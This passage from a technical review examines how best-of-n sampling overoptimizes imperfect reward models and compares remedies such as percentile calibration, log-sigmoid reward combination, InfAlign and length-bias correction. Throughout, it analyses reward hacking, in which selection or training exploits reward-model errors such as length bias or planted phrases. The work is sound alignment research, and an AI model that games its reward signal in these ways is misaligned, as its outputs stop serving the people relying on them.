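For K = 100, the number of samples used in the experiments, the error bound is 0.136 at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about 18,400 samples.

The actual error is smaller near the top of the scale, but so are the differences that matter there. Best-of-512 selects an answer at the 99.8th percentile on average. With K = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile has a 37% chance of beating all 100 samples, in which case it gets the same score as the model's best possible answer. On average, about five of 512 candidates tie at this maximum. The estimate is therefore too coarse to separate the top candidates when n is large, and reward-model errors do the most damage among these candidates.

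Percentiles also discard the size of the gaps between scores. If all answers to a prompt are about equally good, their percentiles still run from 0 to 1, so a method that adds or averages percentiles treats meaningless differences as large ones.

Percentiles can limit selection pressure when used as a stopping threshold. Balashankar and colleagues tested a procedure that draws answers one at a time and returns the first to reach the 85th percentile, with a maximum of 32 draws. It needs fewer than seven draws on average and nearly always returns a random answer from the top 15%, as in top-quantile selection with M = 6.7. In the rank example, this gives a true quality of 0.60, and raising the maximum number of draws wouldn't lower it. A single raw-score threshold for all prompts wouldn't work this way, because almost every answer might pass on some prompts and none on others. The paper used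 the procedure to compare trained models, not to study overoptimization.

### Combining rewards through the log-sigmoid

Developers often want answers with several properties, such as helpfulness and safety, so they score each property with a separate reward model and add the scores. The scale of the scores then determines how much of one property makes up for a lack of another.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a scale from the way reward models learn. The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that a person prefers the first. Call an answer good if a person would prefer it to some reference answer with score $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The probability of this is $\sigma(r(y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid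 function. If judgments of the different properties are independent once the answer is given, the probability that the answer is good in all of them is the product of these probabilities. Its logarithm is the sum

$$\sum_i \ln\sigma\big(r_i(y)-r_{i,\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Suppose two answers have these scores relative to the reference answer:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Sum of log-sigmoids | Probability of being good in both |
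|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +4 | −2 | 2.0 | −2.15 | 12% |
| Y | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | −0.79 | 46% |

The plain sum selects X, whose high helpfulness outweighs its poor safety, but the sum of log-sigmoids selects Y. An extra point of helpfulness would barely raise X's total, because X already beats the reference answer 98% of the time, while its safety score of −2 lowers its total by 2.13.

Giving helpfulness a weight below 0.45 in the plain sum would also select Y, but reweighting doesn't always work. Take three answers with scores (4, −2), (−2, 4) and (0.5, 0.5). For any weights that sum to 1, one of the first two answers has a weighted sum of at least 1, so the balanced answer, at 0.5, is never selected. The log-sigmoid sum does select it, scoring it −0.95 and each of the others −2.15.

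Summing log-sigmoids gives some protection against reward-model errors. Each term is at most zero, so the total can't exceed the lowest term, however much one model overrates an answer. The same formula could combine several reward models for one property. In the five-answer example without C, and with a reference score of 2, it gives D −1.67 and B −2.00, so it selects D, the best answer, while the mean selected B. With C included, it selects C, as the other ensemble rules did.

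In the best-of-n experiment, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues drew up to 191 answers per prompt from a small PaLM 2 model and scored them for helpfulness and harmlessness with two models of 220 million parameters. An answer won if a larger evaluator rated it above the reference model's median on both properties. Answers chosen by the log-sigmoid sum won more often than those chosen by the best weighted sum of raw scores. They attribute this mainly to the log-sigmoid sum combining the two goals better, since best-of-n stayed too close to the reference model for much reward hacking. At n = 191, the KL divergence is only about 4.3 nats.

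The log-sigmoid is strictly increasing, so with a single reward model it does not change which candidate best-of-n selects. It does change the selection probabilities in soft best-of-n. If one candidate beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, a reward model can seldom tell them apart reliably. Yet at λ = 1, soft best-of-n with raw scores makes the second ten times as likely as the first. With log-sigmoids, the second is only 1.01 times as likely.

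The evidence that the transformation reduces overoptimization comes from reinforcement learning, where it changes what the model learns. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found fewer needless lists in helpful answers and fewer stock suggestions to consult a professional in harmless ones. When they combined two rewards, the transformation helped most far from the reference model, where training on raw scores had begun to make answers worse.

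The reference score has to suit the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero everywhere did worse than using raw scores, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt. The reference was the score of a stock refusal for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of each prompt's scores for helpfulness. To compute this percentile, two additional models, fitted to 64 scored answers per training prompt, predicted the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A developer could use such models to set the threshold in the one-at-a-time procedure without first drawing 100 answers to every new prompt.

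### InfAlign: training on a reshaped reward

Best-of-n usually draws from a language model that developers trained to give good single answers. A model trained in the knowledge that someone will select among its answers might do better. Balashankar and colleagues train a policy π to maximize

$$W_n(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $W_n$ is the probability that the best of n answers from π beats the best of n from the reference model. They also consider worst-of-n, in which an attacker draws n answers and keeps the most harmful one. A developer then wants the worst of the trained model's answers to be as harmless as possible.

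They prove that ordinary KL-penalized training solves this problem if the reward is transformed in the right way. The percentile scale makes the transformation easy to compute. Let F(u) be the probability that an answer from the trained model falls at or below percentile u of the reference model's answers. The win rate after best-of-n and the matching training reward are

$$W_n = 1-n\int_0^1 F(u)^n u^{n-1}\,du, \qquad \Phi(u)=-n^2\int_u^1 F(v)^{n-1}v^{n-1}\,dv .$$

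The reward depends on F, and training on the reward determines F, so a developer alternates between the two equations until they agree. This calculation does not require a language model, because only the percentile u appears in the equations.

At the start of training F(u) = u, and for n = 4 the reward rises like $u^7$. If the bottom answer earns 0 and the top answer earns 100, an answer at the median earns less than 1 and an answer at the 90th percentile earns 48. Best-of-4 discards the weaker answers, so there is little benefit in improving them. For worst-of-4 the shape is reversed, and nearly all of the reward comes from avoiding the lowest percentiles.

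In practice, Balashankar and colleagues use simpler exponential curves that came close to the computed optimum. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the reference model and score them.
2. During training, convert each new answer's score into its percentile among those 100.
3. Transform the percentile u into $e^{5u}$ for best-of-2, $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4 or $-e^{-10u}$ for worst-of-4.
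4. Train with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a KL penalty, using the result as the reward.

The experiments used a PaLM 2 model and a larger PaLM 2 judge. At similar KL divergences, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries of Reddit posts than the best competing training method's. On harmlessness, the worst-of-n win rate was up to 5% higher. The gains on helpfulness and summaries were larger at n = 32 than at n = 4. Models trained with either exponential curve beat the competing methods at n = 2, 4 and 32. Step 1 took about 29% of the total training time.

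These results don't show that true quality starts to fall at a larger n. Each win rate is measured against best-of-n from the reference model at the same n, so it can be high even while both models' answers get worse.

There is also reason to expect harm when the top of the ranking is unreliable, because 63% of the range of the reward $e^{10u}$ lies above the 90th percentile. In the rank example, if training on this reward makes the highest-ranked answers 7.4 times as likely relative to the lowest-ranked ones, the shift is only 0.15 nats.

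| n | True quality, reference model | True quality, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.471 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.371 |

The turning point moves from n = 4 to n = 2, and the peak falls from 0.619 to 0.471. Training has made the worthless top answers more common, so it takes fewer draws to find one. The same training would help if the reward model scored the top 5% correctly.

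Balashankar and colleagues claim that calibration reduces reward hacking, based on a test with planted phrases. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred answers in the helpfulness training data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase began the rejected answer. The calibrated reward models ranked more of these pairs correctly than the uncalibrated ones. But percentile calibration keeps the order of answers to a prompt, as they prove, so it can't correct a fixed reward model's ranking of a pair. They mention training separate calibrated and uncalibrated reward models, which might explain the difference. The test doesn't measure how quality changes with n.

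### Training on the true reward of the selected answer

InfAlign trains on the proxy score, so it inherits the proxy's errors. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, let the reward model select an answer during training but reward the language model for that answer's true quality. Each training step goes as follows:

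1. Draw n answers to a prompt and let the reward model select one, y.
2. Find the true quality R(y), for instance by checking the final number.
3. Compare R(y) with b, the average true quality of answers selected for that prompt.
4. Change the language model in the direction

$$(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\;-\;\lambda_n\,(R(y)-b)\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}[r(y')>r(y)]\,\nabla\ln\pi(y')\big].$$

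The first part makes the selected answer more common if it was better than average and less common if it was worse. The second part makes answers y′ that would have outscored the selected answer rarer if that answer was correct, since they could displace it, and more common if it was wrong. The factor $\lambda_n$ grows with n and comes from approximating best-of-n by the tilted policy that soft best-of-n also approximates.

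This could reduce overoptimization without any change to the selection rule. A wrong answer that the reward model overrates does no harm if the language model stops generating it. But the method can correct only the errors that selection exposes during training, and only where someone can measure true quality.

Chow and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on MATH. Training with n = 32 raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. Accuracy also rose at every smaller n, including from 22% to 26% for a single answer. Sampling 32 answers instead of one therefore added about 4.8 points both before and after training. The model got better at the problems, but the reported figures don't show that it gained more from selection or that its accuracy would peak at a larger n.

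For the original model, best-of-n accuracy often fell as n grew. It fell faster at high sampling temperatures, where more of the answers are bad and the reward model has more chances to pick one. At a very low temperature, accuracy rose with n. After training, high temperatures reduced accuracy less, which is some indirect evidence that the model had learned to avoid some answers that mislead the reward model. A stronger test would draw far more than 32 answers and compare the values of n at which the two models' accuracy starts to fall.

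The benefit depends on the particular reward model. Versions that selected answers by true quality in training improved best-of-32 accuracy much less than the version that trained with the same reward model used in testing. A developer who replaces the reward model may therefore have to train again, and one run at the published settings (2,500 steps, 32 prompts per step and 32 answers per prompt) generates about 2.6 million answers.

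Chow and colleagues also treat the case where selection is perfect, as when programs can be run against tests. The goal is then to have at least one correct answer among n. If p is the probability that a single answer is wrong, each correct answer gets the training weight

$$\frac{n\,p^{\,n-1}(1-p)}{1-p^{\,n}} .$$

For n = 32, the weight is 0.85 when 1% of answers are correct, 0.40 when 5% are, and almost zero when half are, because 32 draws will then nearly always include a correct one. On a programming benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. Overoptimization can't occur in this setting, so these gains aren't evidence that the method prevents it.

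Balashankar and colleagues criticize Chow and colleagues' method for having no KL penalty in its objective, which could cause the model to lose other abilities. In their experiments, however, Chow and colleagues did penalize the model for moving away from a slowly updated copy of itself. Because that copy also changes, this constrains the model less than a fixed reference model would.

### Removing a fitted length bias

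A rescaling that depends on something besides the score can change best-of-n's choice. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a proxy score is the sum of an unbiased score and a bonus that depends only on the answer's length. They estimate the bonus and subtract it:

1. Collect the lengths and proxy scores of many answers. No labels are needed.
2. For each length, fit a line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the nearest lengths the most weight.
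3. Reduce the weight of answers far from the fitted trend and fit again, until the trend settles.
4. Subtract the trend's value at each answer's length from its score.

Suppose a 1,800-character answer scores 3.0 and a 600-character answer to the same prompt scores 2.6. If the trend is 2.4 at 1,800 characters and 1.5 at 600, subtracting it gives corrected scores of 0.6 and 1.1, so best-of-n now returns the shorter answer. The correction depends on the bias of the particular reward model, whereas Ichihara and colleagues chose their length term in advance. If a model is biased towards short answers, the correction raises the scores of long answers relative to short ones.

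The correction can remove an error that every member of an ensemble shares, because it uses information from outside the scores, namely the developer's assumption that length and true quality are unrelated on average. Where longer answers really are better, the correction removes credit for real quality. Ichihara and colleagues' results suggest that this happens, since the longer answers among OASST's five highest-scoring candidates tended to have higher gold scores.

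Huang, Qiu and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Correcting for length reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023. Subtracting a fixed penalty per character and then the fitted trend raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, though a few models lost up to about one point. The correction reversed few pairs for reward models with little length bias and more for strongly biased ones. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

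They also used corrected scores to create training data. For about 60,000 prompts, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers and trained language models to prefer the higher one. Compared with training on uncorrected scores, this raised a length-adjusted win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for Gemma-2-9B. The correction takes very little compute, since fitting the trend to 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

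Training selects the best of only five answers, far fewer than the hundreds that best-of-n can use, and the reported results include no curve of true quality against n. True quality could plausibly decline at larger n, because Gao and colleagues thought that reward models might keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The length trend is least certain at unusual lengths, where there are few answers to fit, and a large n can favour answers of those lengths. The trend also averages over all answers of a given length, so a long answer full of padding loses no more reward than an equally long one that needs the space.

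## Testing a method fairly and counting its cost

The tests of the length correction lack a curve of true quality against n. One stored pool of answers can supply such a curve for every n up to the pool's size. This takes less work than drawing fresh answers for each n, since a single best-of-64 result uses 64 answers.

### One pool of answers for every n

For each prompt, draw N answers, score each one with both the reward model and the true measure, and sort them by proxy score from low to high. If $q_i$ is the true score of the i-th answer, the estimated quality of best-of-n is

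$$\hat f(n)=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,q_i .$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of n answers in which the i-th answer wins. Each such group contains answer i and n − 1 of the i − 1 answers below it. With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The four answers, from lowest-scoring to highest-scoring, win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of these pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

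With C removed from the five-answer example, model 1 ranks the remaining answers E, A, D, B from lowest to highest. Their true qualities, in that order, are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The estimate for n = 2 is 0.55, the same as for a random answer. It falls to 0.45 for n = 3 and 0.30 for n = 4.

The formula comes from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a language model that answers questions using a web browser. The formula is unbiased because it averages over every possible group of n answers.

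The estimate becomes noisy as n approaches N because the weights concentrate on a few top-scoring answers. At n = N, the top answer has all the weight. Once n is fairly large, the estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 2N/n − 1 true scores. For a pool of 256 answers, that is about 50 scores at n = 10, 7 at n = 64 and 1 at n = 256. Splitting the same pool into separate groups of 64 would give only four scores to average, so the formula is still the better choice. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, so their results at n = 12,500 use one selected answer per prompt.

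All points on the curve share the same answers, so their errors are correlated and the curve can look more certain than it is. Measuring the decline from the highest point also exaggerates it. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence intervals that account for choosing the highest point. In one test with 500 mathematics problems and 256 answers to each, accuracy seemed to fall by 2.3 points after peaking at n = 8, but the interval ran from −0.3 to 4.8 points, so the fall could have been due to chance.

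Answers with the same proxy score should each get the average true score of their group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which applies the formula to generated images, notes that sorting by correctness instead of proxy score turns the formula into the standard estimate of how often n attempts include a correct one. This estimate is the upper limit for every selection method, and its curve is worth plotting next to theirs.

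The formula works unchanged for any method that gives each answer a score of its own, including ensembles and caution. Best-of-Poisson is a weighted average of the values for different n. For top-quantile selection, which picks at random among the k best of n answers, the weight of the i-th answer becomes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\binom{N-i}{j}\binom{i-1}{n-1-j}}{\binom{N}{n}} .$$

Soft best-of-n, the similarity term and InferenceTimePessimism need a slower calculation, because an answer's chance of being selected depends on the other answers in its group. An experimenter can draw many random groups from the pool and average the results.

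Testing on a pool of answers cannot rule out a decline in quality at values of n larger than the pool. Gui and colleagues prove that changing the quality of the top-ranked fraction δ of answers changes expected quality at a given n by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ of the full quality range. If one answer in 10,000 is worthless but top-ranked, it lowers expected quality by at most 0.3% of the range at n = 32, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000.

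### Gold reward models and checkable answers

The pool formula needs a true score for every answer. Experimenters usually get these scores from a gold reward model or by checking the answers against known solutions.

A gold reward model can score any answer to any prompt and distinguish degrees of quality. It also lets the experimenter control the label errors. Coste and colleagues could reverse exactly a quarter of the training labels and see what changed, which would be impossible with human labels of unknown accuracy.

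This design can't reveal an error that the gold and proxy models share. In the rank example, suppose the gold model also overrated the worthless top 5%. The measured quality of ordinary best-of-n would rise to 0.985 at n = 64, when its true quality is 0.035. Top-quantile selection with M = 4 and a very large pool would appear to reach 0.875, when its true quality is about 0.68. Ordinary best-of-64 would therefore score higher than a method that avoids most of the damage.

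*WebGPT* used a variant of this design in which a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the comparison data, stood in for human preference. The estimates predicted actual human preference well up to n = 64, but according to the paper, they are likely to be too high for sufficiently large n, because selection will eventually exploit the second model's errors too. A separate data split removes mistakes from particular training examples, but not biases that run through all the data. Having people compare a few hundred selected answers at two or three values of n would be a useful but rough check, because the standard error of a win rate is about 3 percentage points with 300 comparisons.

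Using tasks with checkable answers avoids most of this problem, since a reward model's bias toward long or confident text doesn't affect whether a number is right. However, this design covers only tasks with known solutions or reliable tests. It also usually grades every answer as right or wrong, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as a success. Nor can it show whether a method discards excellent answers in favour of good ones, which is the main worry about several of the cautious methods.

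Results on one kind of checkable task may not carry over to another. Gui and colleagues examined 13 trained reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 stored answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was less often correct than the average answer. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, so a study confined to mathematics would have missed them. Accuracy fell from the start in three of the six, those with Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, and dropped by 7.6 to 17.1 points between n = 1 and n = 32.

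### Comparisons that mislead

Perhaps the most common fault is to compare a tuned method with best-of-n at the largest n tested rather than at its best n. In the rank example, soft best-of-64 at its best strength has 17 times the true quality of ordinary best-of-64 but is worse than best-of-4. Relative percentages make such gains look even larger. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement for caution, which is a difference of 11.1 percentage points, and most of that difference disappears when caution is compared with best-of-n at its best n.

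Choosing the strength of a method on the test prompts also inflates its result. If ten settings are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. The real inflation is smaller because every setting uses the same prompts, which usually makes the errors correlated. But many gains in this field are also only a point or two. Coste and colleagues plotted their uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 because it performed best, although other values did almost as well. A fairer procedure is to choose the setting on half of the prompts, measure the result on the other half, and then swap the halves. The n for ordinary best-of-n should be chosen the same way, or the baseline gets an unfair advantage.

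The experimenter should also choose the measure of success in advance. In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, no single softening strength gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations under every type of checker error. Reporting whichever measure improved would make softening look more reliable than it was.

When a reward model is so weak that its highest-scoring answers are worse than random ones, any method that follows its scores less closely will improve the result. Random choice and the method's penalty used alone are therefore important baselines. For the method called caution, the penalty alone beat the combined score on two of three benchmarks, which a comparison with ordinary best-of-n would not have revealed. Testing with a strong reward model as well shows how much the method worsens results when there is no exploitation to correct.

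A reward model's apparent weakness can also come from the test setup. Gui and colleagues gave Tulu-3 8B, a reward model, only the answers to MATH-500 problems, without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at n = 256. When they kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, which could have been chance. The unfamiliar input format may therefore have caused much of the larger drop, since the missing question doesn't explain it alone. A remedy tested in the first setup could have received credit for fixing a formatting problem.

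The same reward model can give different results on the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues saw GSM8K accuracy fall at large n with every reward model they plotted, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B. Gui and colleagues also used that reward model on GSM8K and found no reliable fall, but they used a different reference model and stopped at n = 256, while Yu and colleagues went to 512. Whether accuracy falls depends on the combination of prompts, reference model, reward model and input format, so a remedy that works in one combination may have no decline to fix in another.

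Reporting only peak quality hides the decline that the method was supposed to prevent. In Yu and colleagues' small test of deeper target networks for caution, eight layers and ten layers both peaked at 84%, but accuracy with eight layers fell to 81% at the largest n.

### Compute and memory

Comparing two methods at the same n is fair only if each candidate takes the same amount of computation under both, including the computation for generating and scoring it. Processing one token takes computation roughly proportional to the model's parameter count, whether the model is generating the token or reading it.

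In the main experiment of Coste and colleagues, the generator had 1.4 billion parameters and each reward model had 44 million. Generating and scoring a candidate therefore used 1.444 billion parameters per token with one reward model and 1.62 billion with five, which is 12% more. That is a small increase for the improvement they measured. If each reward model is as large as the generator, using five instead of one triples the compute per candidate, so the same amount of compute produces only a third as many candidates. Their largest reward models, with 1.3 billion parameters, come close to this case.

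Whether the ensemble is still worthwhile depends on how independent its members' errors are. In the example where true quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, selecting from 1,000 candidates with one reward model gives a true quality of 2.29. With five reward models of the same size, the same compute covers only 333 candidates. The result is 2.66 if the models' errors are independent, but 2.30, about the same as with one model, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

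Parameter counts overstate scoring time because a generator produces tokens one at a time, while a reward model processes a finished answer all at once. Memory use follows parameter counts more closely. At two bytes per parameter, five reward models with 44 million parameters each add 0.44 GB to the generator's 2.8 GB, while five with 1.3 billion each add 13 GB.

Huang and colleagues measure compute by the number of answers a method draws and scores. This suits their theory because it doesn't depend on any particular model, but it ignores how much more compute an ensemble of huge reward models uses than a single small one.

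Testing a method also takes computation that using it does not. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor to generate their 12.5 million answers and score them with the proxy and gold models. This is 0.2 seconds per answer, or 42 minutes for one prompt at n = 12,500. Part of that time was spent running the gold reward model, which has five times as many parameters as the generator and would not be needed in everyday use.

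A similarity term requires comparing candidates with each other. If similarity is symmetric, n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 8,128 at n = 128 and about 78 million at n = 12,500. Yu and colleagues consider this quadratic growth impractical even for moderate n. Their objection holds when a network has to process each pair, but cosine similarity needs only one dot product per candidate, taken with the mean embedding.

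InferenceTimePessimism uses one batch of n answers to set its threshold and up to n fresh ones to make the selection. Drawing both batches in full doubles the number of answers generated, but drawing the second batch one at a time and stopping at the first acceptance requires far fewer. The weights average 1, so each fresh answer has about a $1/w_{\max}$ chance of acceptance, and the expected number of draws is at most about $w_{\max}$. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, that is no more than 21, or about 2% extra at n = 1,000, though the user has to wait for the draws. Huang and colleagues avoided the second batch in their experiments by reusing the first.

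In the caution method, the reward model already computes its first ten layers when it scores an answer, so an implementation that reuses their output only has to add the pass through the predictor. Training the predictor is a small one-time job that takes five passes through the training examples on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

| Method | Extra compute for each prompt | One-time work | What true labels are for |
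|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller n | None; saves candidates | None | Choosing n |
| k separate reward models | k − 1 more scoring passes per candidate | Training k − 1 more reward models | Checking that n isn't too large |
| Caution | One predictor pass per candidate | Training the predictor | Choosing the penalty weight |
| Similarity term | One embedding per candidate, plus comparisons | None | Choosing β |
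| Soft best-of-n | Almost none | None | Choosing λ |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Up to n further draws | None | Choosing β |
| Top-quantile selection | Almost none | None | Choosing M |

### Labels

Almost every method needs true scores, like those Khalaf and colleagues use in HedgeTune, because its strength must be tuned to the reward model. Without automatic checking, scoring even 32 answers to each of 250 prompts takes 8,000 judgments.

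A fair comparison tunes every method, including ordinary best-of-n, on the same labels. If the baseline is untuned, a method may beat it only because that method had labels to tune on. Soft best-of-n also has two settings to choose, n and λ, where ordinary best-of-n has only n, so with the same labels its chosen settings are more likely to look good by chance.

Developers could also use the labels to build a better reward model. With a few hundred labels, tuning the selection method is probably more useful, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. With tens of thousands, training another reward model or improving the existing one becomes a serious alternative, and a study of selection methods should include it as a baseline.

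A developer who uses 8,000 labels to choose a setting and then serves a million prompts has used less than one label per hundred prompts. That ratio rises if new kinds of prompts or a new reward model require new labels.

### Comparisons on the same candidates

The published gains for these methods come from different reference models, reward models, prompts and ranges of n, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the methods. The obvious solution is to run all the methods on the same stored candidates. A brief search found no such comparison from 2025 or 2026 by researchers who weren't also proposing one of the methods.

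The test by Gui and colleagues comes closest. They compared two remedies with ordinary best-of-32 on their 65 combinations of task and reward model. The first is their own limit on n, which applies only if the top four of the 32 answers do worse than average on the calibration prompts. The second is soft best-of-n on percentile scores. They chose a setting for each remedy on one half of the prompts and measured accuracy on the other half.

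| | Limit on n | Soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, all 65 combinations | 0.85 points | 0.68 points |
| 95% interval | 0.19 to 1.68 | −0.03 to 1.56 |
| Average gain, the 6 combinations with failing top scores | 9.24 points | 9.16 points |

The two methods differed by 0.17 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the average gain from limiting n came from the six failing combinations. Across the other 59, the limit's average gain was about zero, while soft best-of-n lost almost 0.2 points. The limit also saves compute, since it needs fewer candidates whenever it applies.

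The two methods agree closely on the six failing combinations, probably because any selection made answers worse in three of them. In those three, the best limit is n = 1 and the best λ is 0, so both methods return a random answer. These cases show that it is useful to detect a harmful reward model, but they can't show which method makes better use of an imperfect one.

Gui and colleagues couldn't run InferenceTimePessimism or Hsu and colleagues' Best-of-Tails, because the public data lack the limits of the score range and the reference model's probabilities. Top-quantile selection needs neither. The data also include scores from 13 reward models for the same answers, so they could be used to test ensembles. But there are only 32 answers per prompt, so a decline that starts beyond 32 wouldn't show up.

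Yu and colleagues compared more kinds of method, but in only one setting, and one of the methods was their own. On GSM8K, they compared their method, caution, with chi-squared selection, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, and report that caution resisted the decline best. Combining it with each of the other three gave about the same stability as caution alone. They show the results only as curves. The comparison also used the same weak reward model as their main experiment, and formatting may have affected the results in the same way. The results are some evidence that, when the reward model is weak, using information about the answers themselves helps more than softening or capping the choice, but they don't show which method to use with a strong reward model.
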